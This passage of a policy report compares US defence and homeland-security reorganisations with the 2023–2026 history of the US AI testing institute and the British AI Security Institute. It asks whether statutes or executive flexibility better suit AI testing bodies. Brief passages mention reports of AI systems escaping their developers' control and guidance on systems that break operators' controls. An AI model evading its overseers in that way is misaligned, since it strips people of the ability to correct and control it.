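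Close air support (air attacks on enemies near friendly troops) is stronger evidence for the rivalry explanation. Executive Order 9877 gave the Air Force the job of supporting ground troops, and the Air Force kept that job after Key West. But it cared more about strategic bombing and air combat. In the Korean War it sent jets designed to fight other aircraft, and in the war's second year its radios still could not communicate with the Army's.

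The two services often revised their arrangements without needing Congress. Agreements in 1949, 1951 and 1952 limited the Army's own aircraft by weight or by distance from the fighting. Wilson issued a memorandum in 1956 and a directive in 1957. In a 1966 agreement, the Army gave up transport planes and the Air Force gave up helicopters for supporting and moving troops. The Army still found the Air Force's air support inadequate in Vietnam and developed an attack helicopter. Worried about losing the mission, the Air Force reluctantly introduced the A-10, a plane designed for it, then tried to cut back purchases until Congress forced it to continue.

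In 1986 the Air Force considered giving the Army the A-10 and the whole close air support mission. By then the Army was satisfied with the service it received and did not want to pay for the aircraft, training and staff. Under flexible instruments, the two services had spent nearly forty years negotiating over a task that the Air Force neglected but did not want the Army to take. An AI institute could hold on to a type of test in the same way, long after it had stopped doing it well. Even with permission to reassign the test, its host department would need to check the quality of the work to find the problem.

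The latest update of Directive 5100.01 shows that other political obstacles can have the same effect. Pentagon staff had prepared a comprehensive revision, which needed no vote in Congress, for early 2020. Because of changes in leadership, new priorities and the approaching election, they settled for correcting outdated material. They added the Space Force and Cyber Command but left contentious changes for later.

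Law and rivalry partly overlap as explanations, however. Before the Second World War the Army and Navy had separate laws, committees and budgets, and they seldom fought each other politically. In 1958 Congress refused to give the Secretary a lump sum, so each service kept its own budget and a reason to appeal to Congress against him. The legal structure helped the services resist even where no statute assigned the disputed task.

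Statutes also ended some of the deadlocks. The 1958 Act removed the services from the chain of command for military operations, and the Goldwater-Nichols Act pushed them further towards joint operations after negotiation among them had fallen short. In 1995 a commission Congress had set up to review roles and missions argued that the department should start with what joint commanders needed, rather than with the old debate over which service owned which role.

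Key West and close air support fit the rivalry explanation best, while the Chief Data Officer's reporting line is the clearest case of a law obstructing change. In the cases of the Marine minimum and the innovation unit, statutes protected an organisation or a reporting line but did not control much of the work. ARPA shows that a loose mandate can be useful when nobody yet knows where a new task belongs, but that it leaves the body that takes on the task exposed.

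Forrestal could call the service chiefs to Key West because they belonged to his department. No secretary is in charge of both NIST and the NSA, so a dispute between them over AI testing would be harder to settle in that respect.

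## Two reorganisations in homeland security

The Secretary of Homeland Security has broader power to reorganise a department than the Secretary of Defense does. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002 by combining 22 agencies. Section 872 of the founding law, the Homeland Security Act, lets the Secretary reassign work within the department without new legislation, but not abolish anything established by statute.

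DHS planned two large reorganisations in the 2010s. It asked Congress to make the first, which created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018. The Secretary carried out the second under section 872 in 2017, and Congress agreed to dismantle the resulting office in 2026. Both bodies had statutes by the end of 2018, so having a statute does not alone explain their different outcomes.

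### What section 872 allows

The section, printed in the U.S. Code's *Reorganization*, allows the Secretary to reallocate functions among the department's officers and to create, merge, alter or discontinue organisational units. To do either, the Secretary sends the relevant committees of Congress a notice explaining the reasons and then waits 60 days. The committees do not vote. Vina (2005), in *Homeland Security*, a legal analysis for Congress, says opponents would probably have to pass a law to stop the change. A second route, through a reorganisation plan from the president, probably expired in 2003.

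Under section 872, the Secretary cannot abolish an agency, unit, programme or function that a statute created or requires the department to keep. The Act does not define "organizational unit". Vina thought it might mean something smaller than an agency or bureau, in which case creating a new directorate would need legislation.

A reorganisation in 2005 shows roughly what the Secretary of Homeland Security could change without new legislation. Secretary Michael Chertoff could apparently set up new offices for intelligence and operations by giving notice. But he planned to ask Congress to abolish the post of Under Secretary for Border and Transportation Security, to make the head of policy an under secretary, and to have the director of the disaster relief agency, FEMA, report directly to him. His plan reportedly also returned the Federal Air Marshal Service to the Transportation Security Administration,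 which had lost it two years earlier.

Congress soon took back much of this power by barring DHS, in May 2007, from spending money to carry out section 872. That October the department moved a small support job from one office to another. The job was to train and coordinate about 75 officials on call to lead the federal response to major incidents. *Department of Homeland Security* (2008), a legal opinion from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the spending bar prohibited even this move. DHS had argued that the Secretary could rely instead on general control of the department, the power to delegate, or the housekeeping statute. GAO replied that section 872 limited all three because it was the specific procedure Congress had written for reorganising DHS.

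In GAO's view, a law that gives a secretary power to reorganise can also restrict the less limited powers the secretary already had. If Congress passed a version of section 872 for the Commerce Department, the Commerce Secretary might have to wait 60 days before reorganising the department's AI testing, instead of the 15 days that spending laws have required.

Later budget laws included the spending bar again. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) describes it as blocking any reorganisation under section 872 that Congress has not explicitly authorised. When the bar is in force, Congress must therefore vote to allow a reorganisation under section 872, and notifying Congress and waiting is not enough.

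### From a directorate to a cyber agency

CISA's predecessor was the National Protection and Programs Directorate, which DHS had set up under section 872 in 2007. It grew from a few hundred headquarters staff to more than 3,000 employees and about 13,000 contract guards by 2016, mostly after it took over the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings, in 2009. DHS's *Cyber and Infrastructure Protection Transition Way Ahead* (2016), a report to Congress, describes how the directorate's parts had grown up separately. Its cyber staff and its physical security staff were approaching the same companies, which caused confusion and duplicated work.

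The directorate set up a team to study the problem in June 2014. DHS considered keeping the structure and continuing to improve procedures, an approach that had already cut the steps in hiring someone from over 50 to fewer than 20. It also considered an agency for cybersecurity alone, but rejected this because companies increasingly managed cyber and physical risks together and a second organisation would need its own support staff. DHS decided to turn the directorate into a single operational agency, with one branch for responding to cyber incidents and another for helping companies and local governments prepare. Cyber preparedness then had about 80 headquarters staff and five people in the field. The new branch would add nearly 700 headquarters staff and more than 300 in the field.

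Members of Congress agreed that a reorganisation was overdue, but Nextgov's *Congress vets DHS cyber reorg plans* (2015) reported that some felt left out. On 15 September 2015 the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee and a bipartisan group of colleagues wrote to Secretary Jeh Johnson to complain about a lack of transparency, according to Defense Daily's *McCaul Concerned About Transparency to Review DHS Proposal to Reorganize NPPD*. Three weeks later the House passed a bill that would have required DHS to get Congress's authorisation before reorganising, as Federal News Network (2015) reported. At a hearing the next day, the subcommittee's chairman announced that Johnson had already approved the plan.

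Johnson could not reorganise by giving 60 days' notice under section 872, because the annual spending law barred him from using it. His plan also needed changes to the Homeland Security Act. DHS wanted Congress to establish the new agency by name, let the Secretary appoint two assistant secretaries to help run it, and remove leadership posts that would no longer be needed.

Defense One's *US Homeland Security Could Get Its Own Cyber Defense Agency* (2016) reported that the committee approved a bill by voice vote in June 2016. Despite the easy vote, lawmakers and the department disagreed about the reorganisation. According to MeriTalk (2016), the House bill kept the cyber and infrastructure divisions separate, while Johnson wanted their experts to work side by side. Some lawmakers were also angry that a draft of the department's plan had reached the press before anyone briefed them. No bill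 became law before President Obama left office.

The act that created CISA became law on 16 November 2018, about three years after DHS sent Congress its plan and almost four and a half years after the internal study began. It made the directorate an agency led by a director who reported to the Secretary. After that, no Secretary could abolish the agency under section 872. The government's civilian cyber work predated the act, as the directorate had already been running network protection tools and incident response teams for years.

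Congress also settled some questions about what belonged in the agency. It moved the office that manages fingerprints and other biometric records to another part of DHS, as the department had requested by March 2016. Although Congress fixed the agency in statute, it left one of the harder decisions about its contents to the Secretary. DHS had wanted the Federal Protective Service to be one of the agency's three main branches, but the act instead required the Secretary to choose a place for it after a GAO review.

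The delay caused some difficulty. Congress had already cut $21.6 million from the directorate's 2016 budget because it expected consolidation to make the directorate more efficient. DHS warned that without the new structure, further savings would have to come from its programmes. But DHS was arguing for its own plan, and its warning is not evidence that the country's networks were less secure while Congress deliberated.

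### An office for weapons of mass destruction

The second reorganisation also began with Congress. In a 2013 statement accompanying the DHS spending law, Congress called on the department to "elevate and streamline" its work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2017). The House passed a bill for a merged office in December 2015, but it did not become law. The administration proposed a similar office in its budget for 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Appropriations FY2017* (2016).

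Acting Secretary Elaine Duke then used section 872. In *Hearing of the Emergency Preparedness Response and Communications Subcommittee*, Donovan, a Republican congressman who supported the merger, dates her notice to 6 October 2017 and the start of the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office to early December, once the 60 days had passed. The new office absorbed all of the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office and staff from several other parts of DHS. Donovan said Duke's authority would "only take her so far". She could move the nuclear office's work but could not abolish the office itself, because Congress had established it.

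It is unclear whether the spending bar applied that autumn. If it did, the reorganisation was open to GAO's 2008 objection. If Congress had lifted the bar by then, Duke had a legal option that Johnson had lacked.

A law of 21 December 2018 finished the merger. It abolished the nuclear detection office and the Office of Health Affairs, moved most of their work to the new office, and put an Assistant Secretary in charge. It also included a sunset clause that would close the new office after five years. DHS had been able to start the merger about a year before the law passed by using section 872.

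GAO had examined the plans in April 2016 and recommended that DHS follow established practices for mergers, such as consulting the people affected. DHS responded by asking employees for their views and forming a leadership team. The merger did not quickly solve the coordination problem. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) reports that DHS still had not fully integrated its chemical defence programmes in August 2018. Poor coordination makes duplicated work more likely, but not certain.

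Morale was worse, with the office ranking last among DHS divisions in a 2019 government survey and DHS ranking last among agencies of similar size, according to Bloomberg Government's *Low Morale at DHS Weapons Division Flagged for House Lawmakers*. The office's acting head nevertheless urged Congress not to rush into another major reorganisation. In 2021 GAO still saw low morale and questions about whether the office's programmes worked. HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* describes an earlier letter in which leaders of both chambers' homeland security committees asked DHS about a *Los Angeles Times* report that it had quietly cut or dismantled counterterrorism programmes.

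Later reviews were less critical. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) found that the office was continuing its predecessors' work, including a programme to replace radiation detectors. The state and local partners GAO consulted were generally satisfied with some of the office's coordination, and managers had taken steps to improve morale. By March 2024 GAO reported further progress but still wanted improvements.

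These findings do not show that the Secretary's quick action caused the trouble, because a 2019 survey cannot separate the effects of the merger from problems that staff brought from their old offices. DHS had also been planning the merger for years, so it had more than the 60-day notice period to prepare.

### What happened when the end date came

The *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Extension Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would have given the office two more years and included a provision on employee morale. The House passed it, but it did not become law before the office's authorisation expired in December 2023. Three months later the office's director, Mary Ellen Callahan, told a House subcommittee that the threat of closure had caused great uncertainty and distracted the office the previous autumn. Federal News Network reported that the office had lost 24 of its roughly 240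 employees between October and February. Some would have left anyway, given the office's record of low morale, but losing a tenth of the staff in a few months is serious for a specialist office.

But the office did not close on its end date. Congress kept funding it, and DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* lists 1,020 operations, exercises and other events in 2025. An end date is supposed to make Congress decide clearly on an office's future. Congress never did so here, and staff worked under the threat of closure. Sunset clauses in AI bills could have the same problem.

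Congress did decide the office's future in 2026, through the budget. The Trump administration proposed dismantling the office, and the DHS spending law for the 2026 budget year lifted the bar on using section 872 to do so. The law also adopted instructions on where the office's programmes and money should go. In May, Coyle (2026) reported in a specialist blog post, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, that the office no longer existed. Its training programme had gone to FEMA, and a civil service coordinator would oversee the scattered work instead of an Assistant Secretary. Coyle thought it made sense to move the training and to give the radiation detectors to the border agency, but he expected the loss of an Assistant Secretary to weaken the work's influence in the department.

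He also pointed out that Congress needed to rewrite the section of the US Code that established the office. The spending law had removed the office's money and staff without updating the statute. A separate bill, which congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026) summarises, would have authorised the office until February 2027, but it did not prevent the breakup.

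### Speed, preparation and durability

| | Cyber agency | Weapons office |
|---|---|---|
| First formal study or instruction | June 2014 | 2013 |
| Plan or notice sent to Congress | October 2015 | October 2017 |
| New body begins | November 2018 | December 2017 |
| Body has its own statute | November 2018 | December 2018 |
| End date in the statute | None | December 2023 |
| Position in 2026 | Operating | Dismantled |

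Once a plan was ready, section 872 was far quicker than legislation. The weapons office opened two months after the notice, while the cyber agency took about 37 months to go from plan to law. Both changes took about four and a half years from the first formal step, although that step was an internal study in one case and an instruction from Congress in the other. Most of the time spent on the weapons office passed before anyone used section 872. A similar power over AI testing would therefore save time mainly when officials already agree on what to change.

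The cyber plan had more documented preparation, including a comparison of alternatives and a staff survey. Needing Congress's approval gave DHS a reason to put its case in writing, but it could have done the same work before a section 872 notice. None of the GAO reviews compares how well the two mergers went for staff, so these cases are not enough to conclude that a slower legal route produces a better reorganisation.

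The statute gave Congress a say in how the weapons office ended, which it did not have when the administration dismantled USAID in 2025, but it did not save the office. CISA has lasted, but its statute has not kept its budget safe. In January 2026, a draft spending agreement included money to fill "critical" posts at the agency, according to *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (Federal News Network, 2026). In April, the White House proposed a $707 million cut, according to *New Trump Administration Budget Cuts $707M from CISA Funding* (Alger, 2026).

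Differences other than legal form could explain the outcomes equally well. The cyber directorate had more than ten times as many employees as the weapons office, and it served government agencies and companies that faced attacks every day. The weapons office prepared for rare attacks, which makes success hard to demonstrate. The US AI institute looks more like the weapons office in size, although its cyber testing concerns many of the same people as CISA's work.

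Another difference was that members of Congress wanted to help design the cyber agency, whereas the House had already voted for a merged weapons office before Duke acted. Party control may have mattered too. Johnson, a Democratic appointee, needed approval from a Republican Congress. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers in 2018, when the two statutes passed within five weeks of each other.

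## What happened to the US institute, 2023 to 2026

The US institute has no statute of its own, so its first three years show what happens to a body whose role the executive branch can change without Congress. Some of the changes came through executive orders, but in 2026 officials made several of the most important ones less formally, by requesting them.

### Outliving the order of 2023

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, opens with a list of harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, job losses and risks to national security. Within days, the Commerce Department used its own powers to set up the institute inside NIST.

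President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 with *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The revocation left in place the Commerce Department's decision, the AI work that Congress had assigned to NIST by law, and the money in NIST's research account. NIST also had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service, these gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release.

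This explains why the institute did not close automatically, but not why the new administration kept it when the Commerce Secretary could have closed it at any time. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited its survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. His group wants stronger oversight of AI, so it had reason to describe the institute as popular. The group also pointed out that NIST's work on evaluating advanced AI began during Trump's first term, which may have made the institute easier for the administration to adopt as its own.

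### The renaming of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, more than four months after the revocation. He needed neither a law nor an executive order. The institute stayed inside NIST, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for Carson's group. Carson described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

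The continuity is clearest in testing. The old institute tested models under voluntary agreements, and the Commerce Department said the renamed one would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research. On paper, this put it ahead of other agencies that might want to deal with the same companies. A year later, the president gave the main role in cyber testing to other agencies, which shows that a secretary's description of a body's role can guarantee little.

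The institute's emphasis changed more than its method. Carson said the institute would focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and risks from both American and foreign models. His summary does not mention discrimination, disinformation or job losses, which Executive Order 14110 had named among the harms of AI. However, the order named them in its opening, which does not list the institute's tasks, so the omission is better evidence of a change in government policy than of a change in the institute's daily tests.

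### Changes by request in spring 2026

In April 2026 the White House forced out the institute's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes his removal partly to that dispute. Some officials did too, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times.

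The institute has struggled to keep a leader since then. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST was also serving as the institute's acting director. No statute sets a term or qualifications for the post. A statute might not have kept Burns in the job, though, because presidents can dismiss most agency heads at will.

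In May the Commerce Department removed the institute's announcement of its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website, within weeks of its publication. The department gave no explanation, but the *Journal* reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI security. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and no report suggests that the companies or the institute withdrew from them.

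President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. About a week later the *Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross works in the White House and has no formal authority over NIST. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited him in April to help manage the institute, so he may have been using influence that Lutnick had given him.

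The halt was supposed to be temporary. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, and the Associated Press described it as still in force in November. The public lost information about how particular models performed, but the institute still published voluntary practices for AI incidents in October and draft guidance on testing in November. The Associated Press's statement that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

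No law had required the institute to publish these assessments. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing either. Publication was the institute's own practice, so officials could end it without revoking or amending anything.

The reason for the halt is harder to establish. One possible reason is security, because detailed reports on cyber capability could help attackers choose a model or learn what the government can detect. Some unnamed officials told the *Journal* that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, but those officials may have been on the losing side of that argument. Both motives could have played a part, and a halt of this kind leaves no published reasons to check.

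### The NSA and the cyber threshold

Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) to develop a classified process and a voluntary framework within 60 days. The process was for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

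The order published by the White House gives Commerce, through the director of NIST, a consulting role in both tasks. The Director of the NSA makes the determination about covered models, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department. NIST is not on that list, and the order never mentions the institute.

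Read literally, the order lets the NSA Director set the threshold, because "such a determination" follows a phrase about the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as also letting him decide whether each model meets the threshold. The difference may be small in practice, because whoever sets the threshold on a secret test largely determines which models meet it.

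The federation objects that one official both writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres already working for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners. It accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The president could adopt both proposals without Congress, which is an advantage of using an executive order.

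The order did not take testing away from the institute. It covers only cyber capability, and it preserves any authority that a law gives to an agency. The institute could continue its work on biological and chemical risks and its own cyber tests. But some officials told the *Journal* they thought the order had directed a new group to do what the institute was already doing. This is a form of reassignment in which the old body keeps a task, but a stronger one receives the same task and the power to act on the results.

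A presidential memorandum on national security followed on 5 June. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directed the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to work with industry on securing advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The *Journal* noted that the memorandum's section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the institute.

Executive action was fast in this case, and the administration finished the voluntary framework in August, within about three months of the order. But CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet published it. The institute apparently has a role in the framework. CNA mentions one, and Transformer had earlier reported a prediction that it would be "crucial". Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute runs tests, gives advice or only attends meetings.

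### Tests that did not settle the decision

The government's handling of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 shows the institute's influence better than its formal role does. One of the models, Mythos, could carry out cyberattacks. The Commerce Department imposed export controls (legal restrictions on making sensitive technology available abroad) on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and Anthropic took both offline.

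According to Transformer, the institute seems to have tested the model a few days earlier. Chris Fall, then the institute's head, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the outcome. It describes a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

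This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and outsiders can rarely measure how much a technical briefing affects a decision. But the account is consistent with the law, since the department could restrict the models under its export-control powers and nobody had to follow the institute's findings. Putting the institute into statute would not change that unless Congress also required officials to consider its results.

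In this case, the institute's difficulty was getting decision-makers to use its tests, which also weakens the idea that its main problem was a lack of flexibility. It could test a new model within days, without waiting for a revised mandate. In February it had expanded its work into standards for AI agents, and in October into guidance on AI systems that break their operators' controls.

The institute is allowed to work on new problems such as testing AI agents, but its flexibility does not guarantee the specialists and money needed to solve them. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when they do something as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check only the final result, so they can miss a serious mistake along the way.

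### "Super intelligence" and statutory terms

On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents". The order applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and does not require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

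The order does not change statutory terms and uses the definition of AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so it includes far more than the most advanced models. NIST's legal duties on AI are the same as before the order.

A later part of the order, which could matter more, gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a new statutory definition and changes to existing laws that use the old term. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) stresses that only Congress can adopt such a definition, and that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* includes the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards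 among those the changes might affect. If Congress chose a definition limited to the most capable systems, it might narrow NIST's statutory work while appearing only to update a term.

The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence soon after the order, and news reports were using the new name by 12 October. The order does not mention the institute, but the institute's old name contained the abbreviation that agencies were supposed to drop. Lutnick could have renamed it without the order, as he did in 2025.

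If Congress had set the institute's name in statute, it would have been harder to replace. In September 2025 President Trump wanted to call the Defense Department the Department of War, but the Congressional Research Service describes the new name as only a secondary designation under an executive order. Apparently a president can give a department a second name but can't remove the one Congress wrote into law.

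### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force, in a social media post on 4 October. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names its four leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, and none of them comes from the Commerce Department.

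The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The group will also look at how companies and agencies report AI incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

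The announcement did not change the institute's tasks, since the group's job is to coordinate agencies. But the group's report could lead to another revision of the institute's role, and two of the group's four leaders come from intelligence and defence. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that with these appointments the government is treating model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The inclusion of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, somewhat weakens this criticism.

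### Reporting to the White House

Two news reports in the autumn of 2026 described closer White House control of the institute. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials there, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement at different stages. They rely on different unnamed sources (a White House official and a senior Commerce official in one, two former government officials in the other), so together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

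An informal reporting line changes who gives the institute instructions, but the Commerce Secretary is still legally responsible for it and NIST still holds its budget. The arrangement might not count as a reorganisation under the spending laws, in which case the department would not have to notify Congress.

Critics fear a loss of independence, and told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise judgements on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. They have some grounds for concern, because White House officials had already removed a director, hidden an announcement and stopped the publication of assessments. Cairncross, one of the two men who would supervise the staff, was reportedly among those who ordered that publication be stopped.

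Others see a chance for more influence and money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. The Mythos episode supports this argument. Good tests had little effect that summer partly because the institute was far from the discussion, and an official who works down the hall from the National Cyber Director has a better chance of being heard.

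Both readings could be true, since the institute could gain influence over private decisions while losing its freedom to publish findings that embarrass the administration. Someone who mainly wants the government to respond quickly to dangerous models might accept that trade-off, but someone who wants an independent check on both companies and government would not, because the public could no longer tell whether officials had followed the evidence.

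Companies have an interest in the dispute too. OpenAI called in June for a stronger institute with more resources, and discussed its importance with administration officials. Developers may value its technical skill, but they may also prefer a familiar civilian tester to security officials who could delay a release. David Sacks, by contrast, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment and innovation.

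### A budget of $10 million or $15 million

Published figures for the institute's budget differ because some leave out a loan. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, which matches the ceiling that Congress set in the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law. Transformer gives about $15 million. It adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, because the loan covers two years:

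$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million.

The same loan largely explains why two comparisons with Britain conflict. The Associated Press says the US institute has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million. NIST's budget slides gave $11 million for the US institute in 2026, and the loan does not explain that small difference.

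The $10 million is the better measure of lasting support, because the loan lasts only two years and would normally have to be repaid. The loan does show that officials can find extra money for an institute without a new law, though not enough to change its scale.

In June, NIST presented a plan to raise the institute's funding to $28 million in 2027. This came after Lutnick's invitation to the two White House officials but before the reported move of staff. The increase could reflect the officials' support, the alarm over Mythos, or a request that NIST would have made anyway, so it does not establish whether White House control brings more money.

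### Capability or politics

A change in the institute's role is easiest to attribute to new AI capabilities if a government of either party would probably have had to make a similar change, and to politics if the technology had not changed in any relevant way. Many of the changes since 2023 fit neither description well.

| Change | How officials made it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Institute created, November 2023 | Departmental decision | New capabilities |
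| Executive Order 14110 revoked, January 2025 | Executive order | Politics |
| First renaming and new emphasis, June 2025 | Departmental decision | Politics for the name, unclear for the emphasis |
| Director removed, April 2026 | Request to resign | Politics |
| Testing agreements taken off the website, May 2026 | White House instruction | Unclear |
| Cyber threshold given to the NSA Director, June 2026 | Executive order | New capabilities for the timing, unclear for the choice of agency |
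| Published assessments halted, June 2026 | Request from officials | Unclear |
| Testing framework left unpublished, August 2026 | White House decision | Unclear |
| "Super intelligence" adopted, September 2026 | Executive order | Politics |
| Super Intelligence Force announced, October 2026 | Social media post | Unclear |
| Staff asked to report to the White House, autumn 2026 | Informal request | Unclear |

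Executive Order 14409 is the strongest example of a policy change made in response to AI capability. Once models could carry out serious cyberattacks, an administration that had called for less regulation decided to test them before release. Some of the order's tasks also resemble tasks in Biden's order, so two presidents who disagreed about much of AI policy reached partly similar conclusions. But the technology did not determine which agency should set the threshold, though the NSA's secret knowledge of software weaknesses is a good technical reason for choosing it. The *Journal* also described the order as a win for Cairncross and Bessent, who had pushed for security to count for more in testing.

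The adoption of the term "super intelligence" looks political. The order's stated reason is that the technology has outgrown its old name, but the new term covers every system that the old one did, which it probably wouldn't if capabilities were the reason. The Hindustan Times links the change to growing public hostility towards AI and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

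The Super Intelligence Force is harder to classify. It followed reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control and a public warning from an Anthropic employee when he resigned, both of which are reasons for a government to coordinate its response. It also came a month before the midterm elections, when voters were worried about AI.

### What a statute would have changed

A statute would have made the most difference to publication, which the administration was free to stop. If Congress had required the institute to publish its assessments, with an exception for classified material, Cairncross could not have ended the practice by asking. Officials might have classified more results or delayed the reports, but the members of Congress who asked questions in August could have cited a legal duty to publish.

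The wording of a law would have mattered more to the director's removal than its existence. A statute that created the post without limiting dismissal would not have protected Burns. A fixed term might have made his removal harder to justify, but it would also have made it harder for a future president to replace an ineffective director.

A statute requiring the institute at NIST to test models would probably not have stopped Executive Order 14409, since the president could still have ordered a second set of cyber tests at the NSA. The institute would have kept that duty, but the government would still have used the NSA's threshold to decide which models it asked to see early.

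A more precise mandate with an exclusive list of tasks from 2023 could also have delayed the institute's work on AI agents and control incidents, which it added without waiting for Congress. Still, the record does not show that the institute needed fully open-ended powers. Burns's removal, the halt to published assessments and the hidden agreements did not expand the range of capabilities that the institute could test.

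## What happened to institutes in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Asia

The British institute has no statute either. Ministers have changed its focus, name and place in government without a vote in Parliament, yet it has far more money and influence than its American counterpart. The European Union and South Korea set out their bodies' tasks in law, while Japan put its institute inside an existing agency.

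### From taskforce to security institute

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 and funded with £100 million. The taskforce had three jobs: researching the safety of advanced AI, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. On 2 November 2023 the Technology Secretary turned it into the AI Safety Institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*. The institute continued the safety research, while the other two jobs stayed with the ministry.

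The UK government called the institute permanent and promised to continue the taskforce's funding each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. No law backed either commitment. In evidence published by Parliament, the government told MPs that passing a law takes about a year on average and that the next AI models would arrive within six months.

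In February 2025 a new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a conference in Munich. The change took effect that day, and he informed Parliament ten days later. In a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology), Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". His written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), also presented the new name as a better description of what the staff had always done. He wrote that their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination.

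That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which included plans for early tests for bias. Kyle left bias to other programmes in his ministry. He gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He also planned closer work with the government's defence laboratory and cyber security centre. On paper, a minister removed one subject from the mandate and added another in a single announcement. It is less clear how much the daily testing changed, because the founding paper had only described what the institute would probably do.

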